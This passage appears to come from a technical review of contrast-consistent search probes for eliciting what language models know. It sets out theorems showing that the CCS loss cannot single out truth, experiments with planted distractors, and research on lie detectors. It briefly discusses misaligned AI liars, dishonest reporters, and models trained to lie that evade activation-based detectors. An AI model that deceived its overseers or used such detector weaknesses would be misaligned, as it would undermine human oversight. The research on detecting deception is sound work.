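With scores of ±1, confidence is the same in all three cases, so the variance (4, 2 or 0) depends only on consistency. PCA therefore tends to select a direction that puts the two answers on opposite sides. Belrose and colleagues later published the derivation in a post for EleutherAI, a group that does open research on language models. They conclude that the method is better motivated than it first appears.

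In the last row, a direction with independent scores of ±2 gives both answers the same sign half of the time, but its variance is 8, so PCA would rank it above the perfectly consistent direction with scores of ±1. CCS would avoid this error because its sigmoid keeps large scores from making up for inconsistent ones.

Both methods reward consistency, so Emmons's comparison cannot show that consistency contributes nothing. A close result between them means only that a simpler objective that rewards similar things can replace the CCS loss. Emmons claimed no more than this and included the derivation in the same post. The pairs also depend on the logic of truth, since the people who construct them have to make sure that exactly one of the two answers is right.

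To isolate the effect of consistency, EleutherAI weighted the confidence and consistency terms separately, alongside two further terms, one of which used labels. They trained probes on models that make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears, using easy questions without "Bob", and tested the probes on harder questions with it. In one set of runs, the best settings all gave consistency no weight. These settings ranked a true statement above a false one 64.8% of the time, averaged over all layers, compared with 61.1% for an equal mix of confidence and consistency, which is PCA on differences.

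EleutherAI concluded that the consistency term did harm when they looked across all layers, while the confidence term, which they had suspected was useless, mattered. But the effects were small, and at the layer they would normally have picked, almost any setting that included the confidence term worked. The probes also read the activations at a point in the text that the models' special training had not covered. This is some evidence against the value of consistency, but it comes from a single, rather unusual benchmark.

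### How far the two methods agree

Two methods can have the same accuracy and still get different questions right. Farquhar and colleagues therefore counted how often CCS and PCA on differences gave the same answer. If two methods are right with probabilities a and b, and their errors are independent, they should agree on a fraction ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the questions. Two such methods that are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58%. CCS and PCA agreed more often than this formula predicts in every case that Farquhar and colleagues examined.

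They take the result as support for Emmons and infer that the consistency condition contributes little, because CCS uses the consistency of truth and PCA ignores it entirely. The variance formula contradicts the claim about PCA. If both methods reward consistency, their agreement is not evidence that the condition contributes little. Agreement above the level that independence would predict is also weak evidence, because two methods that read the same activations will probably fail on many of the same hard questions, whatever feature each one finds.

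The agreement better supports another of their conclusions, that a weakness found in one of these methods is likely to affect the others. This matters for their experiments with distracting features, which they ran on CCS, PCA and k-means.

Farquhar and colleagues also compared accuracy across the layers of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. PCA and k-means did as well as CCS or better overall, and their accuracy varied less across random starts at the layer used in the main experiments. Part of CCS's disadvantage arises because Farquhar and colleagues included every random start instead of keeping only the run with the lowest loss.

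### One formula for both methods

Fry and colleagues compared the directions found by CCS and PCA on five datasets and three models, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The average similarity between CCS and PCA directions was 0.17, compared with 0.78 between different runs of CCS and 0.02 between CCS and random directions. Very different directions can still give nearly the same answers. On Amazon reviews, with activations from the encoder of UnifiedQA, CCS was right 94.4% of the time and PCA 94.7%, although the similarity of their directions was about 0.3. This is possible because a direction can lie partly along dimensions in which the activations hardly vary, which changes the cosine similarity but has little effect on the answers.

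To explain the difference, Fry and colleagues designed a loss that can imitate either method. In terms of the scores X and Y, it is

L = λE[(X + Y)²] − (1 − λ)E[(X − Y)²],

for a direction of length one and a weight λ between 0 and 1. They call it the midpoint-displacement loss. X − Y is the displacement between the two texts, and X + Y is twice their midpoint, which is zero when the scores are exactly opposite. A low loss needs a large displacement and a midpoint close to zero.

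They expected CCS to make this trade-off because the sigmoid is steep near zero and almost flat far from it. Scores of −1 and 1 become probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. Scores of 5 and 7 are just as far apart, but they become 0.993 and 0.999, which are nearly equal. CCS should therefore avoid directions along which the midpoints are far from zero.

With λ = 0, the loss depends only on the displacement, and minimizing it is the same as running PCA on the differences. Fry and colleagues searched for the λ that best reproduces the directions CCS finds. The best λ was at least 0.9 for every dataset and model, and the resulting directions had an average similarity of 0.63 with those from CCS. CCS thus gives much more weight than PCA to making the two scores cancel out.

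The extra weight did not improve accuracy on average, since CCS reached 71.1% in these experiments and PCA 73.1%. Individual results differed much more, in both directions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, PCA scored 78.0% and CCS 52.3% with activations from UnifiedQA's encoder. With activations from the decoder, CCS scored 97.8% and PCA 87.3%. A version of the new loss with λ tuned for accuracy averaged 75.6%, but Fry and colleagues needed labels to tune it, so comparing it with a method that uses no labels is unfair. Like Emmons, they conclude that CCS succeeds because of the pairs and that the exact loss is not essential.

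Because of the BoolQ results, they also advised against reading CCS outputs as probabilities. The encoder probe gave more confident outputs than the decoder probe but was right only about half the time. The decoder probe was nearly always right, even though its outputs were close to 0.5.

### Consistency relative to variation

One weakness of a loss that mostly rewards cancelling out is that every pair looks consistent along a direction where the activations barely vary. Scores of 0.01 and 0.02 add up to almost zero, as do scores of 3 and −3, but 0.01 and 0.02 hardly distinguish the two answers.

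Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence loss keeps CCS away from such directions. They removed each term of the CCS loss in turn on Llama-2-7B, using five datasets on which CCS had worked reliably. Accuracy ranged from 87% to 100% with the full loss. With the confidence loss alone, it ranged from 81% to 100% but depended more on the random starting point. With the consistency loss alone, it fell to between 60% and 70%.

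The confidence loss does more than rule out the useless solution of assigning 0.5 to every text. When Schouten and Bloem blocked that solution by forbidding zero weights and removing directions without variation, the consistency loss alone reached only 58% to 74%. They explain this by showing that the confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions of high variance, where the contrast between the two answers usually lies. The consistency loss, which Burns and colleagues derived from negation, is therefore the less important of the two terms, at least on datasets where CCS works well.

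High variance is only a rough guide, however, because the direction of truth may not be the one that varies most. Schouten and Bloem propose looking for relative contrast consistency instead. Along a good direction, the sums X + Y should vary little compared with the scores X and Y.

One way to measure this is to subtract the variation of the individual scores from the variation of the differences: E[(X − Y)²] − (E[X²] + E[Y²]) = −2E[XY]. The consistency column in the table above lists this quantity. An independent direction gets 0 however large its scores are, so it can no longer rank above a consistent one. The amount of variation that disappears when one adds X and Y is also −2E[XY]. In the formula of Fry and colleagues, this objective corresponds to λ = ½, between PCA at 0 and the values close to 1 that approximate CCS.

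The best direction can now be calculated exactly. Let A₊ be the table of normalised activations for the "Yes" texts, with one row per pair, A₋ the same for the "No" texts, and n the number of pairs. For a direction w of length one, −2E[XY] equals wᵀMw, where M = −(A₊ᵀA₋ + A₋ᵀA₊)/n. An eigenvector of M is a direction that M only multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. The highest possible score, wᵀMw, is the largest eigenvalue of M, and the best direction is the corresponding eigenvector.

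CCS may end up with a different probe from each random start, but the matrix M depends only on the data. The same pairs therefore always give the same direction, except for its sign, which truth-disambiguation must still determine. Schouten and Bloem compared the eigenvector with PCA and with 30 random starts of CCS, reading the activations either at the answer or at the full stop after it. Some of the accuracies, in per cent, follow.

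| Dataset and position | CCS, lowest to highest | CCS, median | PCA on differences | Eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, answer | 94–94 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Amazon reviews, full stop | 92–93 | 93 | 53 | 93 |
| Locations of cities, answer | 99–99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Locations of cities, full stop | 98–99 | 98 | 51 | 99 |
| Comparisons, full stop | 92–92 | 92 | 56 | 93 |
| EntailmentBank, full stop | 48–94 | 93 | 86 | 89 |
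| SNLI, answer | 49–90 | 86 | 77 | 82 |
| COPA, answer | 51–68 | 55 | 54 | 53 |

The eigenvector matches CCS almost exactly where CCS is reliable. When the CCS result depends on the random start, the eigenvector avoids the worst outcomes but also misses the best. On SNLI and EntailmentBank, it scored a few points below the median CCS run.

The full-stop results for Amazon reviews, cities and comparisons are the clearest evidence against a strong version of Emmons's view. PCA used the same pairs as the other methods but did little better than guessing. The direction of truth was among its components but was not the first. The second component was right 97% of the time for cities and 92% for Amazon reviews, and the fourth was right 94% of the time for comparisons. Schouten and Bloem think PCA had probably picked a direction with high overall variance, as in the last row of the variance table.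 Burns and colleagues read the activations at the end of the answer, where the contrast is most prominent and the choice of objective matters least, but one token later that choice made a difference of about 40 points.

The other eigenvalues indicate how many ways the two texts in each pair differ. If they differ only in truth, the first eigenvalue should stand out from the rest, as it does for Amazon reviews. On datasets where CCS was unreliable, the eigenvalues were closer together, which suggests that the paired texts differed in several ways.

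One of these datasets is COPA, where the task is to choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme scores along the first eigenvector and found that the scores tracked whether an answer was pleasant or unpleasant. After "The host served dinner to his guests", for example, the guests going hungry scored 3.2 and the guests being gracious scored −2.3. The second eigenvector gave the right answer 70% of the time, slightly more than the best of the 30 CCS runs. Emmons had suggested looking beyond the first component of PCA, and on COPA that works just as well, with 71% accuracy for the second component and 54% for the first. But labels were needed to discover that the second direction was the better one.

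## The view that consistency cannot identify knowledge

Even if Emmons is right, consistency may still point to truth, with simpler methods finding the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in December 2023 that consistency does not single out truth. They dispute Burns and colleagues' first claim, that truth has consistency properties which few other features inside a language model share. If that claim is wrong, a probe can meet every condition of contrast-consistent search (CCS) and still have nothing to do with what the model knows.

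The DeepMind team had originally hoped to use CCS to build a deception detector by comparing what it found in a model's activations with what the model said. They especially liked that CCS needs no labels, because people who write labels can easily confuse what they know, what they think the model knows and what it actually knows. After spending a lot of time trying to make CCS work well enough, they concluded that its loss gives little reason to expect it to find knowledge. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, partly on philosophical grounds.

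### Any labelling can have zero loss

Farquhar and colleagues state in their Theorem 1 that, for every rule that sorts questions into two groups, there is a probe that reproduces the rule exactly and has the lowest possible CCS loss. The rule could sort questions by their correct answers or by coin toss.

The proof constructs the probe. For each question, let it output p⁺ = h for the text that ends in "Yes" and p⁻ = 1 − h for the text that ends in "No". The consistency loss is then

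[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.

The confidence loss is min(h, 1 − h)². Since h is either 0 or 1, one of these two numbers is always 0, and so is the loss. Both terms are squares, so a total of zero is the minimum. The averaged prediction is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h, so the probe answers "Yes" exactly when the rule gives 1.

The table applies this to four questions. One probe tracks the correct answers, and the other tracks whether the question begins with "Is".

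| Question | Right answers: p⁺, p⁻ | Loss | Begins with "Is": p⁺, p⁻ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Is Paris in Italy? | 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is seven larger than two? | 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Can penguins fly? | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

The first probe gets all four questions right and the second gets two, no better than guessing, but both have the same loss. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label four questions, and for each one there is a probe with zero loss. Each additional question doubles the number of labelings.

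The proof is short because CCS calculates its loss one contrast pair at a time. The loss measures only whether a rule accepts one answer to each question and rejects the other, and any rule that sorts questions into two groups does this. The loss does not compare the answer to "Is seven larger than two?" with the answer to "Is two larger than seven?"

### Every trained probe has rivals with the same loss

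Theorem 2 shows that the loss alone gives no reason to expect the probe that tracks truth to have the lowest loss among real CCS probes. Real probes all have some loss, because the sigmoid approaches 0 and 1 but never reaches them. For any probe p and any labelling g, one can construct a second probe that has the same loss as p but answers according to g.

For each question, the construction leaves both probabilities unchanged if p already gives the answer that g requires. Otherwise, it replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. The averaged prediction then also becomes one minus its old value, which switches the answer between "Yes" and "No" unless the average was exactly 0.5.

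The consistency loss can be written as (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)². Replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ changes the expression in brackets to (1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1 = 1 − p⁺ − p⁻. This is the old value with the opposite sign, so the loss stays the same.

The original confidence loss favours outputs close to 0, so turning (0.9, 0.2) into (0.1, 0.8) lowers it from 0.04 to 0.01, while the consistency loss stays at 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prove the theorem for their corrected, symmetrised loss, which is the same for both pairs.

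Going back to the original loss would not help CCS, because a slightly different construction works there. Swapping the two probabilities, from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.9), still moves the prediction for "Yes" from 0.85 to 0.15. The original loss stays at 0.05 because it depends only on the sum of the two probabilities and the smaller of them, and the swap changes neither.

### What the theorems leave open

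In both theorems, a probe can be any function that assigns a number to each text. Ordinary CCS probes are linear, which is a much narrower class. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that a linear probe can express an arbitrary labelling, or that training would find it.

Linear probes cannot express every way of answering that has zero loss by Theorem 1. One such way is to answer "Yes" to everything, which no linear probe can do on the questions used to compute the normalisation averages. Normalisation makes the average activation of the "Yes" texts zero, and likewise for the "No" texts, so a linear probe's average score is the constant b for both sets. It therefore cannot score every "Yes" text above its "No" partner.

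If there are fewer texts than numbers in an activation, a linear probe can fit most other labellings, usually even one chosen by coin tosses. But a probe that fits coin tosses has only memorised them, so its loss on new pairs will be high, which anyone can check without labels. A serious rival to truth has to carry over to new questions, so it must be something that the model itself computes.

To give the probe a low loss, a property must also take a particular form in the activations. Whether a question begins with "Is" doesn't depend on the answer at the end, so a direction that tracks only this gives both texts of a pair the same score. The probe instead needs an XOR feature that combines "the question begins with 'Is'" with "the text ends in 'No'". Truth has the same form, and representing it is obviously useful to a model. It is less clear why a model would represent such combinations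 of unrelated properties, but Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with planted distractors suggest that models sometimes do.

What CCS finds thus depends on inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a learning method to one solution when others fit equally well. These biases can come from the prompt, the model or the training procedure. Farquhar and colleagues point out that nobody has a good argument that any of these biases leads CCS to knowledge. The most prominent feature in the activations may be something other than knowledge.

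If CCS is accurate on questions that people can answer, that is still evidence that it works on those questions. The reason for expecting it to work on questions that nobody can answer was that the logic of truth applies to them too. The theorems remove that reason, because the same logic applies equally to every other labelling.

The theorems do not by themselves refute the claim by Burns and colleagues, which was about features inside a language model. The theorems concern how many functions have a low loss, and a model may represent very few of those functions. Refuting the claim requires naming features that are consistent, different from truth, and likely to exist in a model.

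### Popular belief and other coherent properties

Levinstein and Herrmann propose "true and commonly believed" and "believed by most people" as examples. Their argument rests on the rule that the probabilities of any statement and its negation add up to one. Let x be a sentence and P(x) the claim that people commonly believe it. The negation of "x is true and commonly believed" is "x is false or not commonly believed", so

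Pr(x ∧ P(x)) + Pr(¬x ∨ ¬P(x)) = 1,

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The equation holds for any other property P as well. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that coherence alone cannot distinguish a representation of truth from representations of other concepts.

The equation is correct, but it does not quite match what CCS does. CCS applies the same probe to a sentence x and its negation, rather than pairing a property of x with the negation of that property. The difference matters for a truth that few people believe, such as "bats can see" if most people think bats are blind.

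| Property | "Bats can see" | "Bats cannot see" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Believed by most people | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| True and believed by most people | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True or believed by most people | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The two mixed properties fail the test, so consistency can rule them out in this case. A probe could still pass by tracking a mixed property in one sentence and its opposite in the other, as in the construction from Theorem 1, but a linear probe may not be able to do this.

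Popular belief satisfies the consistency test without any such device, and it is the more worrying of the two examples. A probe that tracks popular belief is a human simulator, the kind of reporter that Christiano and colleagues wanted to avoid. If a dataset contains only facts that most people know, all four properties have the same value for every statement, so neither consistency nor accuracy can separate them.

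A stricter method could add more rules, such as requiring that a probe never rate "A and B" as more probable than A. Burns and colleagues had already mentioned "and" and "or". Levinstein and Herrmann accept that checking all the axioms of probability would exclude some properties, but they deny that it would come close to isolating truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain why in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, using the property of being true in some other possible world. In a world where bats are blind, "Bats cannot see" is true, "Bats can see" is false, and "Bats cannot see and cats are mammals" is true. All the laws of logic hold in that world, as they do in the actual one.

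Extra consistency rules would exclude labelling statements by their first word, because that labelling breaks the rules when two questions are combined. But ten logically independent statements can still be labelled true or false in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways that obey every rule of logic, so logic cannot determine which labelling is correct.

### Simulated characters

Other possible worlds matter here only if language models represent them. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to represent many, because the models have to predict text by people who disagree. When someone who thinks the Earth is flat writes a post, the next sentence depends on that belief, even though it is false. A model that predicts such posts well probably represents the writers' beliefs.

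The beliefs of a reasonably coherent character obey the same consistency rules as knowledge. Someone who thinks the Earth is flat denies that it is round, and accepts the combined statement "the Earth is flat and cats are mammals". Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect better consistency rules to eliminate crude distractors, such as a random word at the end of the prompt, but not the opinions of a simulated character. Christiano and colleagues noticed a version of this problem before CCS existed, when they pointed out that a dishonest reporter can also keep its answers consistent.

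There is less evidence for this argument than for the theorems. In the distractor experiments, the probes' outputs often matched a character's stated opinion, but this could have simpler explanations than the model simulating the character's beliefs. The DeepMind team also looked for cases they had not planted, using statements that people with a certain political stance would tend to get wrong. They hoped to find CCS probes whose outputs matched the beliefs that go with that stance, but found only inconsistent probes with low accuracy.

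The team could not tell why. The hypothesis might be wrong, the model (Chinchilla, from 2022) might be too weak to detect the pattern, or the code might have a bug. The probes also failed to generalize from the training statements to the statements the team used to interpret the probes. Afterwards, most of the team still considered the hypothesis about 90% to 95% likely and one member gave it 75%, though they said they had been more confident before.

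### Whether the candidates are few enough to check

Burns had answered this objection in advance by guessing that a model would consistently represent only a few truth-like features. Farquhar and colleagues expect many more, because representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. A model also has room for these features, because a network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions.

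Part of the disagreement is about what "consistently" means. A model may work out a political group's beliefs only when the text is about that group. The list for any one prompt could then be short, as Burns expected. But the DeepMind authors point out that if the model's own knowledge also appears only with some prompts, it might be missing from the list too.

The number of consistent directions can also be far larger than the number of features a model computes. Suppose a model stores each of 20 unrelated facts along its own dimension, with 1 for the true statement and −1 for its negation. The direction (1, 1, …, 1) sorts all of the statements correctly. Changing the sign of any entry gives a direction that is wrong about that fact but equally consistent and confident. Since each of the 20 signs can be changed independently, there are 2²⁰ consistent directions of this kind, more than a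 million.

Real models probably do not store facts so separately. They may store them in groups, such as claims that one political party accepts and another rejects, and then every combination of groups gives a candidate. Even if there are many candidates, one labelled fact from each group would be enough to choose among them, provided that every group contains a fact that people can check.

Even a short list may be hard to check. Burns's test looks for confidence on questions too hard for people, so it can only rule out human opinion, and the DeepMind researchers reply that simulated characters do not have to be human. A very capable AI might represent what another equally capable AI would conclude, and that feature would also show confidence on those questions. It might even simulate an agent almost identical to itself but wrong about the point in question, because working out what would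 follow if one were wrong is an important part of reasoning.

Burns had considered one non-human character, a misaligned AI that lies. Researchers might find both the model's belief and a feature for what the liar would say, without knowing which is which. The liar's false statements are the ones on which the two features disagree. Burns guessed that a liar must track its lies, so those disagreements should be easier to predict from the liar's representation than from the representation of the model's belief. This might work for a liar, but a simulated agent that is honestly mistaken has no lies to track.

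A defender of CCS could appeal to simplicity instead. If a model represents truth along a single direction, while simulating someone's opinion takes a more complicated calculation, a search restricted to linear probes should find truth first. This is possible, but the method's success would then depend on the probe's simplicity rather than its consistency. The same assumption would also help an ordinary probe trained with labels on easy questions, so it gives no particular reason to prefer CCS.

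The DeepMind authors find it moderately plausible that an AI agent stores its own knowledge differently from that of the characters it simulates. A search would then have to look for a property that distinguishes the two, and they tried but failed to think of one. Alternatively, a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs apart from those of its characters, which would leave nothing further for a probe to find.

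### Whether models have coherent credences

So far the critics have granted that a model's knowledge is consistent. CCS assumes that if a model gives a statement a certain credence, or degree of belief, it gives the negation one minus that amount. The DeepMind researchers doubt this. Keeping probabilities coherent across many related claims is NP-hard, even approximately, so no known method is fast on all large cases. They suspect it would be easier to build an AI that could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else than one whose probabilities are mostly coherent.

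If a model's credences are incoherent, a search for consistency may miss them. Suppose a model assigns 0.7 to "Yes" and 0.5 to "No". A probe that output these numbers exactly would have a consistency loss of 0.04 and a confidence loss of 0.25, for a total of 0.29. This is worse than the baseline of 0.20 for a constant output. A probe for a superficial feature that cleanly separates the two texts would have a loss close to zero.

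Levinstein and Herrmann show that CCS would distort even coherent credences. If a model gives 0.6 to a statement and 0.4 to its negation, a probe that reports these values has a loss of 0.16. Reporting 0.99 and 0.01 instead lowers the loss to 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards 0 and 1 however unsure the model is. At best, the output shows which answer the model considers more likely. Loss functions that reward accurate probabilities require the correct answers, which CCS was designed to do without.

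They add that a good forecast based on someone's views need not be that person's belief. If an uncle is always wrong about the stock market, one can forecast well by reversing his predictions. But he does not believe the reversed forecasts, and he buys shares according to his own. Likewise, a probe could extract accurate answers from activations that the model uses in a quite different way.

Herrmann and Levinstein therefore treat coherence as one of four requirements for a belief-like representation. The representation should also be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer, take the same form across subjects, and play an appropriate part in producing the model's output. All four requirements come in degrees. People are not perfectly coherent either, but it is still useful to say they have beliefs. Coherent probabilities are difficult to compute, which is a problem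 for a method that relies on consistency but does not show that models lack beliefs.

Levinstein and Herrmann also reject the argument that a model cannot have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. An investor who cares only about profit may still need accurate beliefs about companies to make money. Similarly, tracking what is true may help a model predict text. It will not help in every situation, so they regard whether language models have beliefs as largely an empirical question.

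### How confident the critics are

Five of the six DeepMind authors polled themselves when they announced their results. They were more than 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to directly help put alignment strategies into practice, and 70% confident that the same is true of the wider family of methods that search for consistency without labels. Their lower confidence about the wider family is reasonable because the theorems apply only to the CCS loss, and the case against future methods depends mainly on the argument about simulated characters.

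They also named three results that would substantially change their minds. The first is a demonstration, based on a model's internal mechanisms, that an agent encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge. The second is an unsupervised loss whose logical structure gives strong reason to expect it to find the agent's own knowledge. The third is an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features a method has recovered.

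The DeepMind researchers disagree with Burns and colleagues mainly over the need for an objective test, among other points. Burns and colleagues measured accuracy against the right answers, but a simulated expert who agrees with the human labellers on those questions would score just as well as the model's own knowledge. The DeepMind researchers therefore see no evidence in the original experiments that CCS recovered the model's knowledge.

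Such a test requires models whose beliefs researchers can establish another way, and these are hard to make. *Did you lie?*, a recent evaluation of lie detectors, found that most existing models trained for this purpose do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. The researchers trained 13 new models that write out their reasoning, and used that reasoning as evidence of what the models believe. Detectors generally did better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on models that had learned to lie in training.

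## Do the probes learn distracting features?

The theorems of Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind do not settle whether a linear probe trained on a real model ever learns a distractor, a property unrelated to the right answer, instead of truth. To test this, the team planted distractors in the prompts and checked whether the probes predicted the right answer or the distractor.

They used three datasets from the original experiments: film reviews (IMDb), questions about passages (BoolQ), and short descriptions whose topic the model must pick from two options (DBpedia). One model was Chinchilla-70B, which predicts the next word. The others were T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also used, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained further to follow instructions.

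They ran each method 50 times with different random seeds, which for CCS means different starting weights, and reported every run. Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss. The new results therefore show how often a single CCS run learns a distracting feature, but they don't show which result the original procedure would have given where the runs disagree.

### Two random words

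In the simplest experiment, each prompt is a film review followed by "Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this example is" and one of the two labels. Farquhar and colleagues added a full stop and a random word after the label, "Banana" for half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. Both texts of a contrast pair end in the same word, so the word doesn't indicate which label is right.

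CCS, PCA on differences and k-means all predicted the sentiment of the reviews well from Chinchilla's activations when the reviews had no extra words. With the extra words, accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. PCA and k-means separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews instead. The CCS runs split into two groups, and many of the runs predicted the random word with 100% accuracy.

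The activations still contained the sentiment, since a probe trained with labels could find it. When the researchers plotted the activations, the reviews separated by sentiment, but less clearly than by random word. The set-up favours the distractor, though, because these methods use the activation at the last token of the text, which is now part of the random word.

Results on the other datasets and models were less uniform. On DBpedia, Chinchilla's activations varied most along the direction of the right answer and second most along that of the random word, so PCA and k-means did well, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. T5-11B's results were much like Chinchilla's on reviews and passages, with lower accuracy throughout, but on DBpedia no unsupervised method beat guessing. The random words affected T5-FLAN-XXL less, although some CCS runs still learned them.

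### An opinion stated in the prompt

Few real datasets have "Banana" or "Shed" at the end of every text, so Farquhar and colleagues tested a more natural distracting feature. The new prompt introduces a character called Alice as an expert on film reviews and adds, "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." A sentence after the review gives Alice's opinion, which the researchers chose at random. The text then ends in "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

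On Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. The CCS runs no longer split into two groups. The team found the problem at every layer they examined, and a similar pattern on the other two datasets and in T5-11B.

In T5-FLAN-XXL, mentioning Alice's opinion once had too little effect, so the researchers repeated it in further sentences such as "She says it's clearly positive." With five mentions, the methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion in this model too, although CCS still did so only in some runs. The researchers suspect that instruction training made the model more robust.

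The DeepMind team cautions in a footnote against concluding that the probe has found a simulated character's beliefs, the kind of feature they had warned about. The word "positive" or "negative" occurs twice near the end of each text, once as Alice's opinion and once as the proposed answer. A probe that registers only whether the two words match would give exactly the same results without representing what anyone believes. The prompt also states that everyone copies Alice, which makes agreement the most natural continuation, so a probe that tracks how expected the last word is would also follow Alice's opinion.

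### An opinion the model has to infer

In the third experiment, the prompt shows Alice choosing the topic of three short descriptions, then gives a fourth without anyone's opinion about it. In the default version, Alice always chooses correctly. In the modified version, she gets the album right but the two companies wrong, and the text explains that she avoids the answer "Company" because she dislikes capitalism. For the fourth description, the probe can give either the right topic or the answer Alice would give.

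Half of the test descriptions were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues used only the other half to decide which of the probe's two groups counted as "true". If they had included the company descriptions, they might have swapped the labels of a probe that was wrong about companies and hidden the effect they were looking for.

Almost half of the CCS probes trained on Chinchilla gave Alice's answer when the topic was a company, though they did fairly well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly kept giving the right topic for companies, but a plot of the activations showed four clusters that one could divide either by the right answer or by Alice's. The researchers take this as a sign that these methods are sensitive to the change too.

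The probes did not follow Alice's opinion in either of the other models. T5-FLAN-XXL gave accurate probes with both prompts. The T5-11B probes were much better on companies than on other topics with either prompt. They had apparently learned to recognise companies but not to tell the other thirteen topics apart. The evidence that an implied opinion affects the probes therefore comes from one method and one model.

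The wording of the prompt also makes it unclear what counts as a mistake. The final text states that Alice says "Choice 1", not that the topic is choice 1. If the description is about a company and choice 1 is the wrong topic, that statement is probably true, since Alice avoids the right answer. A probe that follows Alice could therefore be tracking whether the statement is true. This makes the result less damning but not more reassuring, because runs that differed only in their starting weights produced probes that tracked different things, and the method provides no way to tell which one a given probe tracks.

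### The same tests on smaller models

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) repeated all three experiments on openly available models. The table shows the percentage accuracy on the right answer for film reviews with Mistral-7B, which has a tenth as many parameters as Chinchilla.

| Distractor | CCS | PCA on differences | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
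| Random words | 53 | 51 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56 | 68 | 85 |

The random words did as much harm as Farquhar and colleagues had reported, but the stated opinion did less. PCA kept some of its accuracy. Most CCS probes did no better than chance on the sentiment, but only a few seem to have picked up Alice's opinion instead. In the other models that Laurito and colleagues tried, the opinion was often a distraction, but a weaker one than in the original experiment.

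Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the third result at all. On three models, most CCS probes gave the right topic whether or not Alice disliked companies. A probe that followed Alice would score 0% on company questions, and none came close to that. In Mistral-7B, PCA got every company question right. They think the most likely reason is model size, because a model with 7 billion parameters may not represent Alice's bias as clearly as one with 70 billion. If so, the problem would get worse as models grow, and a method without labels would be most useful for the most capable models. But results from a single large model are weak evidence for such a trend.

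The small models could predict Alice's answers. Once Alice disliked companies, the accuracy of the models' own answers on company questions fell from 96% to 39% in Mistral-7B and from 97% to 17% in Llama-3-8B, while the probe still gave the right topic. This is closer to what Burns and colleagues had hoped to see than most of their own results with misleading prefixes, which seriously misled only one model. The models were not wrong, however, because the prompt asked for Alice's answer.

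### Why normalisation does not remove the distractor

At first sight, none of these experiments should work, because "banana" occurs in both texts of a pair. A probe that detects only this word therefore has a high consistency loss, and subtracting one text's activation from the other's should remove the word's contribution altogether.

This happens because the model also represents an XOR feature that combines the random word with the proposed answer. Let a be 1 if the proposed answer is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative". Let b be 1 if the random word is "Banana" and −1 if it is "Shed". The XOR feature can then be written as the product ab, which is 1 when a and b are equal and −1 when they differ. Suppose the activation is just the three numbers (a, b, ab). Centring, the part of normalisation that subtracts averages, then works as follows.

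| End of the text | Activation | Average for that answer | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| "positive. Banana" | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |
| "negative. Banana" | (−1, 1, −1) | (−1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, −1) |
| "positive. Shed" | (1, −1, −1) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, −1, −1) |
| "negative. Shed" | (−1, −1, 1) | (−1, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 1) |

Centring removes the first number, which records the proposed answer. The third number remains because it averages to zero within both the "positive" and the "negative" texts. Subtracting the second text of each pair from the first then removes the second number, since b is the same in both. The result is (0, 0, 2b), which is (0, 0, 2) for every "Banana" review and (0, 0, −2) for every "Shed" review.

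A probe that reads the third number therefore meets every condition of CCS, because it gives the two texts of a pair opposite scores and its confidence can be arbitrarily high. It labels every "Banana" review "positive" and every "Shed" review "negative". If the model did not represent ab, the difference would be (0, 0) and the random word would not affect the probe's answers.

Truth enters the differences in the same way. Let t be 1 if the review is positive and −1 if it is negative. A text is true when the proposed answer matches the review, so its truth is the product at. Centring leaves at in place, and the difference between the two texts is 2t. Centring by proposed answer cannot remove the distractor and keep the truth, because the two have the same form. Someone who knew about the random words could remove ab by averaging the "Banana" texts and the "Shed" texts separately, but nobody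 can group texts by a distractor they haven't noticed.

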